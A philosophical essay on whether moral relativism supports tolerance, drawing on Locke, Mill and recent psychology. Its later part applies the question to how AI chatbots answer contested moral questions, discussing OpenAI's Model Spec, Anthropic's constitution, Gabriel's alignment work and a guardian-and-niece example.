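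A correlation also does not show which trait comes first. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Yilmaz and colleagues in which making people more tolerant of other groups also made them less inclined to see morality as objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites research by David Rose and Shaun Nichols in which a desire to punish led people toward objectivism. In both cases, people's attitudes toward others seem to have influenced their views about the nature of morality, which is the reverse of what Prinz claimed. Both effects could exist, since someone might become a relativist because she is tolerant and then grow more tolerant as a result.

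Moss and colleagues suggest that people may also express relativism to show that they are tolerant. When two friends disagree about a film, one of them can end the argument by saying that it is a matter of taste. Saying that morality is relative might keep the peace in a similar way. In one of their studies, participants' answers about whether morality is objective depended on whether they were trying to impress someone who shared their moral views or someone who did not. But in another study, telling participants that either kind of person would evaluate them made no difference. The signaling theory is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, some of the link between relativism and tolerance comes from people wanting to appear tolerant.

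To test Prinz's claim directly, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about relativism and see how they then treat those they disagree with. Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, report that relativism tends to make people more tolerant, but also makes them doubt their own beliefs and behave less morally. In four studies, they tried to increase tolerance without these other effects by presenting moral issues as practical problems to solve instead of as abstract beliefs. Participants then showed more tolerance and less outrage toward people who disagreed with them, and did not behave less morally.

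This suggests that people can become more tolerant without being taught relativism. But the study doesn't cleanly compare relativism with objectivism, because the participants also came to see morality as less universal. That change may have made them more tolerant, or they may have been less angry about a problem than about a challenge to their beliefs.

Even if better experiments confirmed that relativism makes people more tolerant, that would not be evidence that relativism is true, since false beliefs can have good effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out, this effect would count in favor of relativism only if tolerance is good in some sense. A's people think it is, so they might want their schools to teach relativism. B's general could read the same studies and decide that his soldiers should not be taught it.

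## Whether tolerance needs relativism

People who accept that relativism does not entail a universal duty of tolerance may still hesitate to reject relativism, because they fear that the alternative is worse. If polygamy is wrong for everyone, it is wrong in society A, and people who think so may seem to have no reason to leave A's polygamists alone. In *Is Morality Relative?*, the philosopher Michael Garnett says he once shared this fear. He grew up hearing his anthropologist mother's friends tell stories about distant peoples, and he assumed that anyone who rejected relativism had to claim to know all the moral answers and to be entitled to impose them on others. He later concluded that people who reject relativism need not claim either.

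### From "wrong for everyone" to "we should stop it"

Tilley sets out this fear as an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Objectivists think that some actions are wrong whatever a society's norms are.
2. Anyone who thinks this must also think that we have to interfere with societies that practice those actions.
3. To interfere in this way is to be intolerant.
4. So objectivists are committed to being intolerant of those societies.

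The argument fails at step 2, because whether polygamists are acting wrongly does not settle what other people ought to do about it. For example, a man who breaks a promise to visit his mother acts wrongly, but his neighbors are not entitled to drag him to her house.

The English philosopher John Locke made the same point about religion in a 1685 letter, which appears in *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010). Some people argued that rulers should not tolerate idolatry because it was a sin. Locke answered that everyone considers greed, uncharitableness and idleness sins, but nobody thinks rulers should punish them. Even lying was punishable only when it injured others.

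An objectivist who wants to invade A therefore needs more than the claim that polygamy is wrong. She has to add at least that it is the kind of wrong outsiders may prevent by force, and that an invasion would not do more harm than polygamy does. Many objectivists would reject both additions. Tilley gives an example of a rule they could accept instead, on which we should interfere with an action only if:

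- it seriously violates someone's autonomy or causes significant physical or psychological injury;
- the person doing it is not defending an innocent person from harm; and
- interfering is likely to remedy the harm.

Under this rule, nobody should stop a woman from knocking down an attacker to save a child, even though she injures him. Society C should also leave willing adult spouses in A alone, even if C's people are certain that polygamy is wrong for everyone. The rule may permit C to prevent forced marriages, but not through an invasion that would leave the brides worse off. Bennigson's argument led to much the same advice for agent relativists in C, but Tilley's rule does not require relativism.

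Tilley needs to show only that objectivists can consistently accept his rule, and that people who accepted it would seldom interfere with others. He does not insist that the rule is correct. People who accepted it would still try to stop child abuse, but he denies that this is the kind of intolerance that is a vice.

Objectivism does not entail tolerance either. B's general could be an objectivist and reject Tilley's rule, or claim that polygamy always injures wives. But if something like the rule is true for everyone, he is mistaken, whatever B's code contains. Garnett makes a similar point about colonialism. Most nineteenth-century Europeans believed they were justified in imposing their values on their colonial subjects. An objectivist can still say that imposing them was unjust, but an agent relativist who judges those Europeans by their own code cannot.

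### Locke on belief and force

Locke wrote his letter just after Louis XIV had withdrawn the limited toleration that French Protestants enjoyed. He argued that governments exist to protect people's lives, liberty and property, not their souls. He also argued that governments could not save souls by force, because salvation requires sincere belief, and fines and prisons can only make people pretend. Even if force could change minds, it would lead most of the world into error, because rulers disagree about religion and each thinks his own is true. Locke defended toleration even though he believed there was "but one Truth, one way to heaven". He thought that even a church that was plainly right would have no right to destroy another.

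The claim about force is the weakest part of this case. Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), agreed that force cannot convince anyone directly. But he thought most people adopt a religion out of habit and then refuse to examine it, so moderate penalties might make them listen to arguments they would otherwise ignore. Locke replied that England's penalties fell on dissenters, however carefully they had thought, and spared everyone who went to the official church without thinking at all. This is a good criticism of the English laws, but it might not apply to a law that made everyone study religion. Locke's point about rulers still applies, since a ruler with a false religion would use the same power to make people consider *his* arguments.

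Wolfson (1997), in *Toleration and Relativism*, describes Proast's further charge that Locke's toleration would turn into unbelief and moral relativism. Locke had suggested that rulers should punish vice and leave worship alone. Proast answered that refusing to worship God properly was also a vice, and that if Locke could exempt it from punishment, other people might want to exempt vices they were fond of, such as polygamy. Locke replied that people could call polygamy, theft and murder virtues if they liked, but renaming them would not protect anyone from the law. He had exempted only articles of faith and ways of worship.

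This answer keeps Locke's position clear of relativism, but it greatly limits what he can protect. As Wolfson puts it, Locke's toleration covers competing ideas of salvation but not competing ideas of the good. Locke would not let a congregation sacrifice a child, but he would let it sacrifice a calf, because anyone may kill his own calf at home. By the same test, a religious group could not practice polygamy where the law forbade it to everyone else. His argument about belief would not help the group either, because force can prevent a second marriage without changing anyone's mind. Locke also refused to tolerate churches that would not teach toleration, and atheists, who he thought could not be trusted to keep promises.

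### Mill on liberty and error

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) extended tolerance to how people live. He argued that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others. If someone is ruining only his own life, other people may argue with him, avoid him and even despise him, but they may not punish him. One of Mill's reasons was that a person cares more about his own life than strangers do and knows far more about it. Another was that when the public interferes in purely personal matters, it probably does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place", because most people consider only their own preferences.

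Mill also appealed to human error. *Module 6*, an online text on freedom, includes his remark that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A similar thought made Garnett a relativist when he was young. Mill concluded instead that people and whole ages can be mistaken, which assumes there is something to be mistaken about.

Mill's position on Mormon polygamy shows that someone can strongly disapprove of a practice and still tolerate it. *Mill’s “Harm Principle”* includes a passage in which he says that nobody disapproves of polygamy more than he does, and that it violates the principle of liberty by chaining half the community. He nevertheless opposed suppressing it by force, because the women had entered their marriages voluntarily and people who disliked the community's ways could leave. He thought opponents could send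 missionaries to preach against it.

Mill would protect conduct only if it causes no definite damage to others and no definite risk of it. He thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. The boundary is hard to draw because people who harm themselves often harm their families too, as Mill admitted. He also excluded children and, notoriously, societies he considered "backward", which he thought a despot might rule for their own improvement. A defender of other cultures would have to stop excluding those societies, but could do so without becoming a relativist.

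### Respect for people who disagree

Another reason for tolerance is respect for people's ability to think for themselves. Two people may consider a moral question honestly and carefully and still disagree, because the question is hard and their lives have taught them different things. If one of them forces the other to comply, she treats his judgment as if it counted for nothing. Mark Goldie, who edited Locke's writings, finds an early version of this idea in them. In his reading, Locke thought that we should respect sincere believers even when their beliefs are ill-founded, because an honest search for the truth is worth more than holding it by accident. This kind of respect leaves room for criticism, and Locke thought that everyone was free to argue others out of their errors.

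This ground protects moral disagreements as well as religious ones, and Wong's justification principle is one way to state it precisely. It gives much less protection to people who deny others the same respect. A father who forces his daughter to marry cannot reasonably demand that outsiders respect his judgment while he overrides hers. This ground is also hard to apply, because people disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. B's general may say that nobody who had thought carefully could approve of polygamy. An objectivist can reply that he is wrong, but she has to show it by examining the arguments for polygamy, not just by disagreeing with him.

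### Whether tolerance entails relativism

An objectivist can therefore be tolerant for several reasons. Ressler argues more generally that tolerance does not entail relativism. He starts from the premise that anyone who tolerates a practice either knows which views of it, if any, are correct or does not know. A person who knows may believe correctly that one view is correct, that none is, or that several are. The table applies these cases to a woman who tolerates polygamy.

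| What she knows | Why she might be tolerant | Does relativism follow? |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know which view is correct | The polygamists might be right | No, because not knowing the answer does not show that there are several |
| Only one view is correct, and polygamy is wrong | She respects people's autonomy | No, because she is tolerating an error |
| No view is correct | She feels sympathy for people who are deluded | No, because this is a kind of nihilism |
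| Several views are correct | Polygamy is wrong by her standard but not by theirs | Only because she already accepts relativism or something like it |

Relativism follows only in the last case, where she assumed it, or at least some form of pluralism, from the start. So her tolerance gives us no independent reason to think relativism is true.

Ressler needs only one possible case in which someone is tolerant and relativism is false to refute the claim that tolerance entails relativism. The woman who knows that polygamy is wrong for everyone but respects other people's autonomy provides one. She is also the clearest example of tolerance in the table. If she did not know whether polygamy was wrong, she might be restraining only a suspicion, and if she thought that no moral view was correct, it is unclear what moral disapproval she would have left to restrain.

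The case in which several views are correct supports relativism less than it seems to. An objectivist might think that monogamy and polygamy are both permissible for everyone, much as there can be more than one good way to raise a child. She would accept both ways of life without being a relativist, but she would not be tolerating them, because she would object to neither.

### The price of self-doubt

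A relativist can grant all this and reply that objectivists can become tolerant only by losing confidence in their own values. *The Way Things Go* quotes Prinz's claim that relativism spares people a choice between "debilitating self-doubt and arrogant self-assurance". On this view, objectivists who are sure that they are right will look down on everyone who disagrees. A relativist can remain sure that polygamy is wrong by her standard while recognizing that it is permissible by someone else's. In *The Way Things Go*, Pérez-Navarro develops this into the dilemma that objectivists must either claim to be infallible or suspend judgment.

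That dilemma leaves out most objectivists, who can act firmly on a view they admit might be wrong. A doctor does this when she operates on a patient who almost certainly has appendicitis. Garnett compares these objectivists to scientists, nearly all of whom accept that even their best theories might be mistaken.

The reply also assumes that objectivists are tolerant because they doubt their own views. Suppose a surgeon is sure that an adult patient is making a terrible mistake by refusing an operation. She may still think she must not operate without his consent. Her restraint comes from respect for his right to decide, so it would not weaken if she became more certain about the medicine. She is not arrogant just because she thinks he is wrong. If she were, appraiser relativists who call other people's moral claims false would be arrogant too.

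Prinz's complaint has more force against people whose tolerance rests entirely on doubt. If someone leaves polygamists alone only because they might be right, her reason weakens as she becomes surer that they are wrong. Mill's argument from error has this weakness on its own, which is one reason to combine it with his other arguments. But relativism is not the only remedy, since Locke's arguments and the appeal to respect apply even to people who are confident they are right.

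Self-doubt can also be useful, and relativism may leave less room for it. A relativist can doubt whether she has understood what her society's deeper standards imply, so Garnett goes too far in arguing that when she says "abortion is permissible, but I might be wrong", she can mean only that she might have misjudged what her culture thinks. But once she is sure what those standards imply, she has no further moral truth to be wrong about. Even if B's general knows exactly what B's code requires, he can still ask himself, on the night before the invasion, whether the code is mistaken about polygamy, provided he is an objectivist and not a relativist who judges by that code.

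## Relativism as a basis for tolerant or neutral AI systems

Locke and Mill asked when governments and neighbors may act on their moral views. Companies that build AI chatbots face a similar question. People from many societies ask these systems for moral advice, and one company decides how its system will answer all of them. If morality is relative to cultures, it may seem that the company has no business choosing one culture's answers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

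1. Moral judgments are true only relative to a society's moral standard.
2. The people who use an AI system live by many different standards, and no standard is more correct than the others.
3. So the system should not favor any of them.
4. It should therefore take no side on contested moral questions, or else answer each user by local norms.

The two options in the last step, taking no side and following local norms, can conflict. If people in society B expect everyone to condemn polygamy, a system can't follow B's norms there without taking a side. Following local norms also need not make a system tolerant, since a system that followed B's code would help B's general plan his invasion of society A.

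Taking no side also differs from tolerance, which requires disapproval. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. If OpenAI's employees disapprove of tobacco companies but let the model help, they are tolerating the user's project. A chatbot with no view about tobacco does not disapprove of the project, so its help is not tolerance.

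### Who makes the argument

Few AI researchers make this argument outright. Many worry that AI systems spread Western values, but they usually appeal to the diversity of people's beliefs, which an objectivist can also recognize. For example, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell et al., 2022) quotes a warning by Birhane and Cummins that what one society considers ethical may not be received the same way in another society or at another time. That is a claim about how people will react, so it is closer to descriptive relativism than to moral relativism.

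Prabhakaran and colleagues also quote a view that comes much closer. On this view, one society may properly consider lawful what another regards as a human rights violation, and so "Western ideas of human rights should not be imposed upon Third World societies." But the view comes from the debate over human rights, not from a proposal for AI, and they quote it to reply to it.

The strongest version of the argument probably starts from honesty. Suppose that assessor relativism is true and that designers want their chatbot to say only true things. "Polygamy is wrong" is then true as people in B assess it and false as people in A assess it. A chatbot that talks to both groups can avoid saying anything its listener must call false by changing its answer to suit the listener, or by only reporting what each code contains. "B's code forbids polygamy" is true no matter who assesses it. The argument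 is more pressing when a chatbot has many users. A traveler who lectures people in A is one voice among many, but a chatbot that gives everyone in A the same moral advice might gradually change A's morality.

Relativism does contribute something to this version, since an objectivist who knew that polygamy was wrong could honestly tell everyone so. But the argument also needs the premise that speakers should say only what is true by their listeners' standards. B's designers could reply that a chatbot condemning polygamy speaks truly by B's standard, and that they see no reason to use A's. The worry about changing A's morality needs a further premise, that it would be bad if A's people came to think differently, and B's designers might welcome that change.

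### A rule for every designer

People who want AI systems to take no side usually want this rule to bind every designer, including those in B. This raises the same problem as a universal duty of tolerance, because if relativism is true, the rule holds only relative to codes that support it. A designer in B can accept relativism, observe that B's code requires people to speak out against polygamy, and build a chatbot that does so. Anyone who says that she has acted wrongly, whatever her code requires, is making a nonrelative moral judgment.

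A company in A can still adopt the rule for its own products, just as A's people can go on valuing tolerance.

The claim that technology has no values, which philosophers call the neutrality thesis, may lead some people to think designers can avoid moral choices. Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in a 2014 paper whose title begins "Guns don't kill, people kill". The thesis describes technology, whereas a neutrality norm is a rule about what people, states or AI systems should do. Someone who thinks a chatbot could favor one morality over another, but should not, accepts the norm and rejects the thesis.

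Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that the thesis that technology is value-neutral fails for AI agents. Pitt had argued that values guide decisions and that a bridge or a razor makes no decisions. But an AI agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so it needs some way of ranking its options. Swoboda and Lauwaert cite experiments with text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of moral values behaved more ethically than agents without one. These results show that designers can make some kinds of conduct more likely than others, though not that the agents cared about anything.

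A chatbot's designers influence whether it answers a moral question, lists several views, changes the subject or refuses to discuss it. OpenAI (2025) may go too far in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which held that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. A librarian who won't discuss abortion with visitors is not endorsing the current law. But she has a reason for her silence, perhaps that people should be able to borrow books without hearing her opinions. A designer who makes a chatbot silent also needs a reason, and moral relativism doesn't provide one, because it gives no more support to silence than to speaking.

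### Whose code governs a chatbot

Agent relativists need to know who is acting, and when a chatbot gives moral advice, that is unclear. At least four people or groups have some claim to supply the standard:

- the developer, which trained the system;
- the deployer, a business that offers the system in its own app or website;
- the user, who asks for the advice and may act on it;
- the person affected, who may never have used the system.

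Kagan's distinction between the society people belong to and the place where they are does not settle which society's moral code applies to a chatbot. A chatbot does not belong to a society in the way its users do. It also has no obvious location, since the data center, the company's headquarters and the user's phone may be in three different countries.

Perhaps the developer acts through the chatbot, much as a newspaper acts through its editorials. This seems reasonable, but it would mean that the developer's own moral code determines what the chatbot ought to say, even to users who reject that code. That would disappoint people who hope that relativism will protect other cultures from foreign companies.

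Appraiser relativism does not settle the matter either. The developer, the deployer, the user and the person affected can each assess the chatbot's advice by their own standard. Their verdicts may differ, and relativism does not rank them.

OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks the company's own rules above instructions from developers, its name for businesses that build on its models, and ranks developers' instructions above those of users. OpenAI defends this ranking as a way to give people as much freedom as safety allows. Someone who is affected by a model's advice but gives it no instructions has no place in the chain, although OpenAI's rules against causing harm may still protect her.

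### The guardian's question

Suppose a man is the guardian of his adult niece and asks a chatbot whether he may choose her husband. Three moral codes are involved:

- By the developer's code, an adult chooses her own spouse and a guardian has no say.
- By the uncle's code, a guardian chooses, and his niece's agreement is unnecessary.
- By the niece's code, a guardian chooses, but she may refuse his choice.

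The chatbot could tell the uncle that he may not choose, tell him that he may choose without her agreement, or describe the three codes without taking a side. The table shows which answers are true under each code.

| Answer | Developer's code | Uncle's code | Niece's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, you may not choose for her." | True | False | False |
| "Yes, and you don't need her agreement." | False | True | False |
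| "Moral codes differ about this", followed by a description of each | True | True | True |

Being true by every moral code is not enough to make the third answer the right thing to say to the uncle, though it may tempt a relativist to choose it. "Paris is in France" is also true by every code. There are also many accurate ways to describe moral codes. The chatbot could mention only codes that favor the uncle, or begin with his niece's. It could add that the law requires her consent, or that she may be in danger if she refuses. The choice could matter a great deal to the niece, but relativism does not help a designer make it.

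An agent relativist may have to conclude that the second answer is true but that it would be wrong for the chatbot to give it. Choosing the husband is the uncle's act, so his code applies, and that code allows him to choose. Giving him this advice is a different act. If it is the developer's act, the developer's code applies, and that code may forbid helping a guardian overrule an adult woman. The niece also acts rightly by her own code if she refuses. Since agent relativism implies that neither relative acts wrongly, it doesn't settle which of them the chatbot should help.

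According to contextualism, whether the chatbot's answer is true depends on whose standard it is using. The first answer is true if it uses the developer's standard, and the second is true if it adopts the uncle's, as a diner with no preferences might judge a dish by her friend's taste. Contextualism explains what makes each answer true, but it does not recommend a standard for the chatbot to adopt. Assessor relativism lets everyone involved evaluate the answers by their own standards, which is what led them to disagree in the first place.

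The designers need a moral premise to choose an answer. If they think families should settle such matters by their own customs, they may prefer the second answer. If they think an adult should not have to marry against her will, they will want the chatbot to tell the uncle that he needs his niece's agreement. None of the three answers includes this, although it fits the niece's code. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also requires the free and full consent of both spouses. A system designed to respect the declaration would therefore protect her right to refuse even if her own code did not.

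### Gabriel's objection to imposing values

AI researchers who object to "imposing" values often do so without relying on relativism. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks how to choose values for AI without letting some people "simply impose their views on others". He thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines.

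Gabriel doubts that any current moral theory contains the whole truth. But his argument does not depend on this doubt, because he also considers what would follow if we became confident that one theory was true. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value.
2. Even if we knew the true moral theory, evidence and argument alone probably would not persuade everyone to accept it.
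3. So if we designed AI to follow that theory, we would be imposing values on people who reject them.
4. People are free and equal, so they should live under principles they could reasonably agree on.
5. So we should look for such principles, and for a fair way of choosing them.

The argument depends on its fourth step. The first three describe disagreement and what would happen if designers ignored it, so someone who believes that wise people should rule everyone else could accept them and still build her own morality into every machine she sells. The argument passes the earlier test of removing relativism from the premises, since Gabriel never relied on it, but it fails without the premise that people are free and equal.

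Tilley distinguished judging people by our morality from forcing it on them, and Gabriel's concern is closer to force. In his view, an attempt to build the true morality into powerful technologies could lead to domination. This is a greater worry for systems people cannot avoid, such as the algorithms Gabriel mentions that recommend whether to release American prisoners on parole. A prisoner cannot choose a different algorithm, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's moral advice can usually stop using it. That would become harder if everyone came to depend on a few chatbots.

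Gabriel also considers the proposal that AI should follow local norms. He finds it appealing to align a system with the principles of justice of the society that uses it, provided that those principles have the right kind of support. Americans did something like this when they criticized parole algorithms for departing from their own legal system's ideas of fairness. But Gabriel gives three reasons to look for more global principles as well:

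- A society may support oppressive practices. Gabriel thinks only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would permit every society's conception of justice, or let whoever governs a territory decide how to use AI there.
- Decent societies can still come into conflict because they disagree about what is right.
- Advanced AI may be a global technology, like the Internet, that designers cannot easily divide into national versions.

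Gabriel also argues that designers cannot make AI ethical just by having it learn from what people do and believe, because people could be mistaken. A relativist could accept part of this, since a society's members may misunderstand their own deeper standards. But a simple relativist cannot say that the standards themselves are mistaken, whereas Gabriel's argument allows that criticism.

One could object that Gabriel imposes a value too, since some people deny that everyone is free and equal. He claims only that political agreement on principles can "largely" avoid the problem. He could add that ruling people without asking them is worse than requiring them to share power. That reply is plausible, but it depends on the value of equality and would not persuade someone committed to hierarchy. If Gabriel wants the premise to bind that person too, he will need a justification other than relativism.

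### Human rights and participation

Prabhakaran, Gabriel and colleagues call their concern "value imposition". They point out that most research on AI fairness takes place in the West and uses Western data, while companies sell the resulting systems around the world. Western values then shape these systems, and the people affected have little opportunity to discuss or challenge those values.

The argument seems to depend mostly on the last point. Suppose a company in society A built a chatbot only for people in A, and a few male elders chose its values without consulting any women. No foreign values would be involved, but if people ought to have a say in the values of systems that affect them, A's women would have good reason to complain. A relativist who looked only at A's moral code might have to tell them that the elders had done nothing wrong.

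Prabhakaran and colleagues propose universal human rights as a basis for AI that works across cultures. They find support for these rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, and note that people have claimed them in indigenous rights movements and the Arab Spring. They also point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union. Their proposal reopens an old dispute, because the declaration came out of the United Nations project to which Herskovits addressed his 1947 statement on cultural relativism.

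One reply to the relativist objection that moral norms vary draws on the political scientist Jack Donnelly's view that human rights have "relative universality". On this view, the rights are a minimal response to values found in many cultures and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. A government with police and prisons can threaten people in much the same way wherever they live, so they have a common reason to want protection.

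This is a good answer to someone who thinks human rights are only a Western idea, but it is less complete as an answer to a relativist, because even if nearly every society supports a right, a society that rejects it may have a code by which no such right exists. Widespread support makes a standard easier to agree on, but it does not make the standard universally valid. Prabhakaran and colleagues need not claim that it does, because they are looking for values that can guide AI across many societies. They claim that respecting human rights is necessary for ethical AI, not that human rights cover everything important.

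They treat the charge that human rights are a form of imperialism as a separate objection. They concede that Western states have sometimes used human rights for political purposes, but reply that anticolonial movements also used them to resist foreign control. This objection concerns power and history, and an objectivist could also raise it. Someone in a formerly colonized country may reasonably distrust a chatbot from the country that colonized it, even if the chatbot's moral advice is correct.

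### Pluralism without relativism

A pluralist can think that several values matter for everyone, so pluralism is not just another name for relativism. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes an AI system based on pluralism and explicitly rejects relativism. In Yaacov's view, liberty, equality and loyalty may all be important and still conflict, with no single formula for ranking them, so more than one decision can be morally acceptable.

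Yaacov's proposed system has two layers. The universal layer sets what he calls a moral threshold, which excludes some arguments and actions everywhere. Designers would first train the system on works of moral philosophy that reject relativism. They would then show it cases in which a reasonable principle leads to an indefensible result. For example, the principle of maximizing happiness might support killing one person to give their organs to five others. The system should learn to recognize similar mistakes in new situations.

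The local layer adjusts how much weight the system gives to different values, within the threshold. People in one country might care more about rewarding achievement and people in another more about equality, and the system could accommodate both. People in a city with little crime might put privacy ahead of security, while people in a more dangerous one might accept more surveillance. But the system would reject a local preference for discriminating against a religious minority.

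Because careful moral reasoning takes time, Yaacov suggests using the system to train a faster one that imitates its decisions. He presents the design as a conceptual blueprint, not a working system, but it still shows that designers can adapt AI to different cultures without relativism. In the guardian case, the local layer might give weight to the family's role in arranging a marriage, while the threshold would presumably prevent the uncle from overruling his niece's refusal.

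It is difficult to decide where the threshold lies. Yaacov thinks it should exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though an established moral theory might support the refusal. Some people who accept that theory would say the system had taken the wrong side in a serious philosophical dispute. Any threshold will exclude somebody's considered view, so the designers have to defend it by moral argument.

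Yaacov rejects relativism because it provides no way to reject oppressive norms across cultures. This objection is stronger against agent relativism than against appraiser relativism. An appraiser relativist could justify designing the same threshold by her own code, though she would have to admit that someone with a different code could correctly reject it. The objection shows that designers who want to justify the threshold to everyone need more than relativism, but it does not show that relativism is false.

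### The reasons behind OpenAI's rules

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new edition names five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

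Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) describes the rule similarly and mentions growing criticism of chatbots that flatter users.

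This default counts against following local norms by guessing a user's culture and endorsing whatever people there believe. A chatbot that did this with the uncle would be telling him what it thought he wanted to hear. OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms, but it connects this with care for the people affected and with reliable work. A chatbot can follow local customs, as a guest follows her hosts' table manners, without adopting local views on moral questions such as marriage.

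OpenAI's main reasons for restraint are autonomy and intellectual freedom. In March 2026, it wrote that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, it called forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and wrote that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically similar. He quotes OpenAI's new warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency.

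These reasons would still hold if relativism were false. OpenAI could believe that euthanasia is wrong for everyone and still think that people should reach their own conclusions about it. If relativism were true, the reasons would apply only under standards that value autonomy or intellectual freedom. A company whose moral code required it to save users from error could accept relativism and still train its chatbot to press moral views on them.

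One sentence in OpenAI's March post sounds more like relativism. The company says models often deal with questions on which "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that there is no correct answer, or only that people do not agree on one. The words "upon which everyone can agree" favor the second reading, which an objectivist can accept. Even the first reading would not entail that a model should stay neutral.

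Relativism also has difficulty explaining the exceptions in the 2025 edition. OpenAI wanted the model to give context without taking a stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. If the reason for neutrality were that all moral truth is relative, that reason would apply to slavery too. OpenAI seems to have thought that some moral questions are reasonably open and others are not, or that fundamental rights matter more than neutrality.

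The uncle's question could fall on either side of this line. An arranged marriage is a contested custom if his niece is free to refuse it, but it violates her rights if she isn't. For the first kind of case, another example from the 2025 edition may help, about the *jirga*, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI approved of an answer that described why communities trust these councils and mentioned criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights. It disapproved of an answer that said modern courts should probably replace them. A similar answer about arranged marriage could describe the custom respectfully and still mention consent.

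Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's position to be that a model should warn people about a bad decision but let them make it. That is reasonable when a man wants to send an angry email, but less reasonable when he is deciding whom his niece will marry, since helping him decide may prevent her from deciding. Because two people's agency is at stake in this case, respecting human agency does not require deferring to the user.

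### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. But Anthropic also asks for restraint on contested political and moral questions. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with opposing views. By default, Claude should discuss their views fairly and generally not volunteer its own opinion on an issue such as abortion, but it should not pretend that the evidence is balanced when it is not.

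This argument rests on fairness and professional roles, and it does not need relativism. A judge who keeps quiet about abortion in court may be certain that her view is true for everyone. Anthropic also leaves open whether there is one true ethics that binds all rational beings, so it cannot be relying on the claim that there is none. Even if relativism were true, Anthropic would still need a standard to justify having a chatbot act like a judge rather than a preacher or a campaigner, whose roles require them to take sides.

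In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

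The order's main justification is that ideological agendas can make a model's answers less accurate, and that the government should not buy models that sacrifice truth to them. This reason mostly concerns facts, so it would still hold if moral relativism were false. An official can want an accurate history of a war without having a theory of what makes moral judgments true. The requirement also would not follow if relativism were true. A government whose moral code valued loyalty above accuracy could accept relativism and buy chatbots that praised its leaders.

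Anyone who writes a neutrality rule also has to separate ideological judgments from ordinary ones. The order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, but many supporters of such programs would say they are asking only for fair treatment. OpenAI has to draw a similar line between euthanasia and slavery, and Anthropic has to decide which questions reasonable people disagree about. Relativism provides no basis for drawing these lines, because if it is true, "slavery is wrong" is as relative as any opinion about euthanasia or diversity programs.
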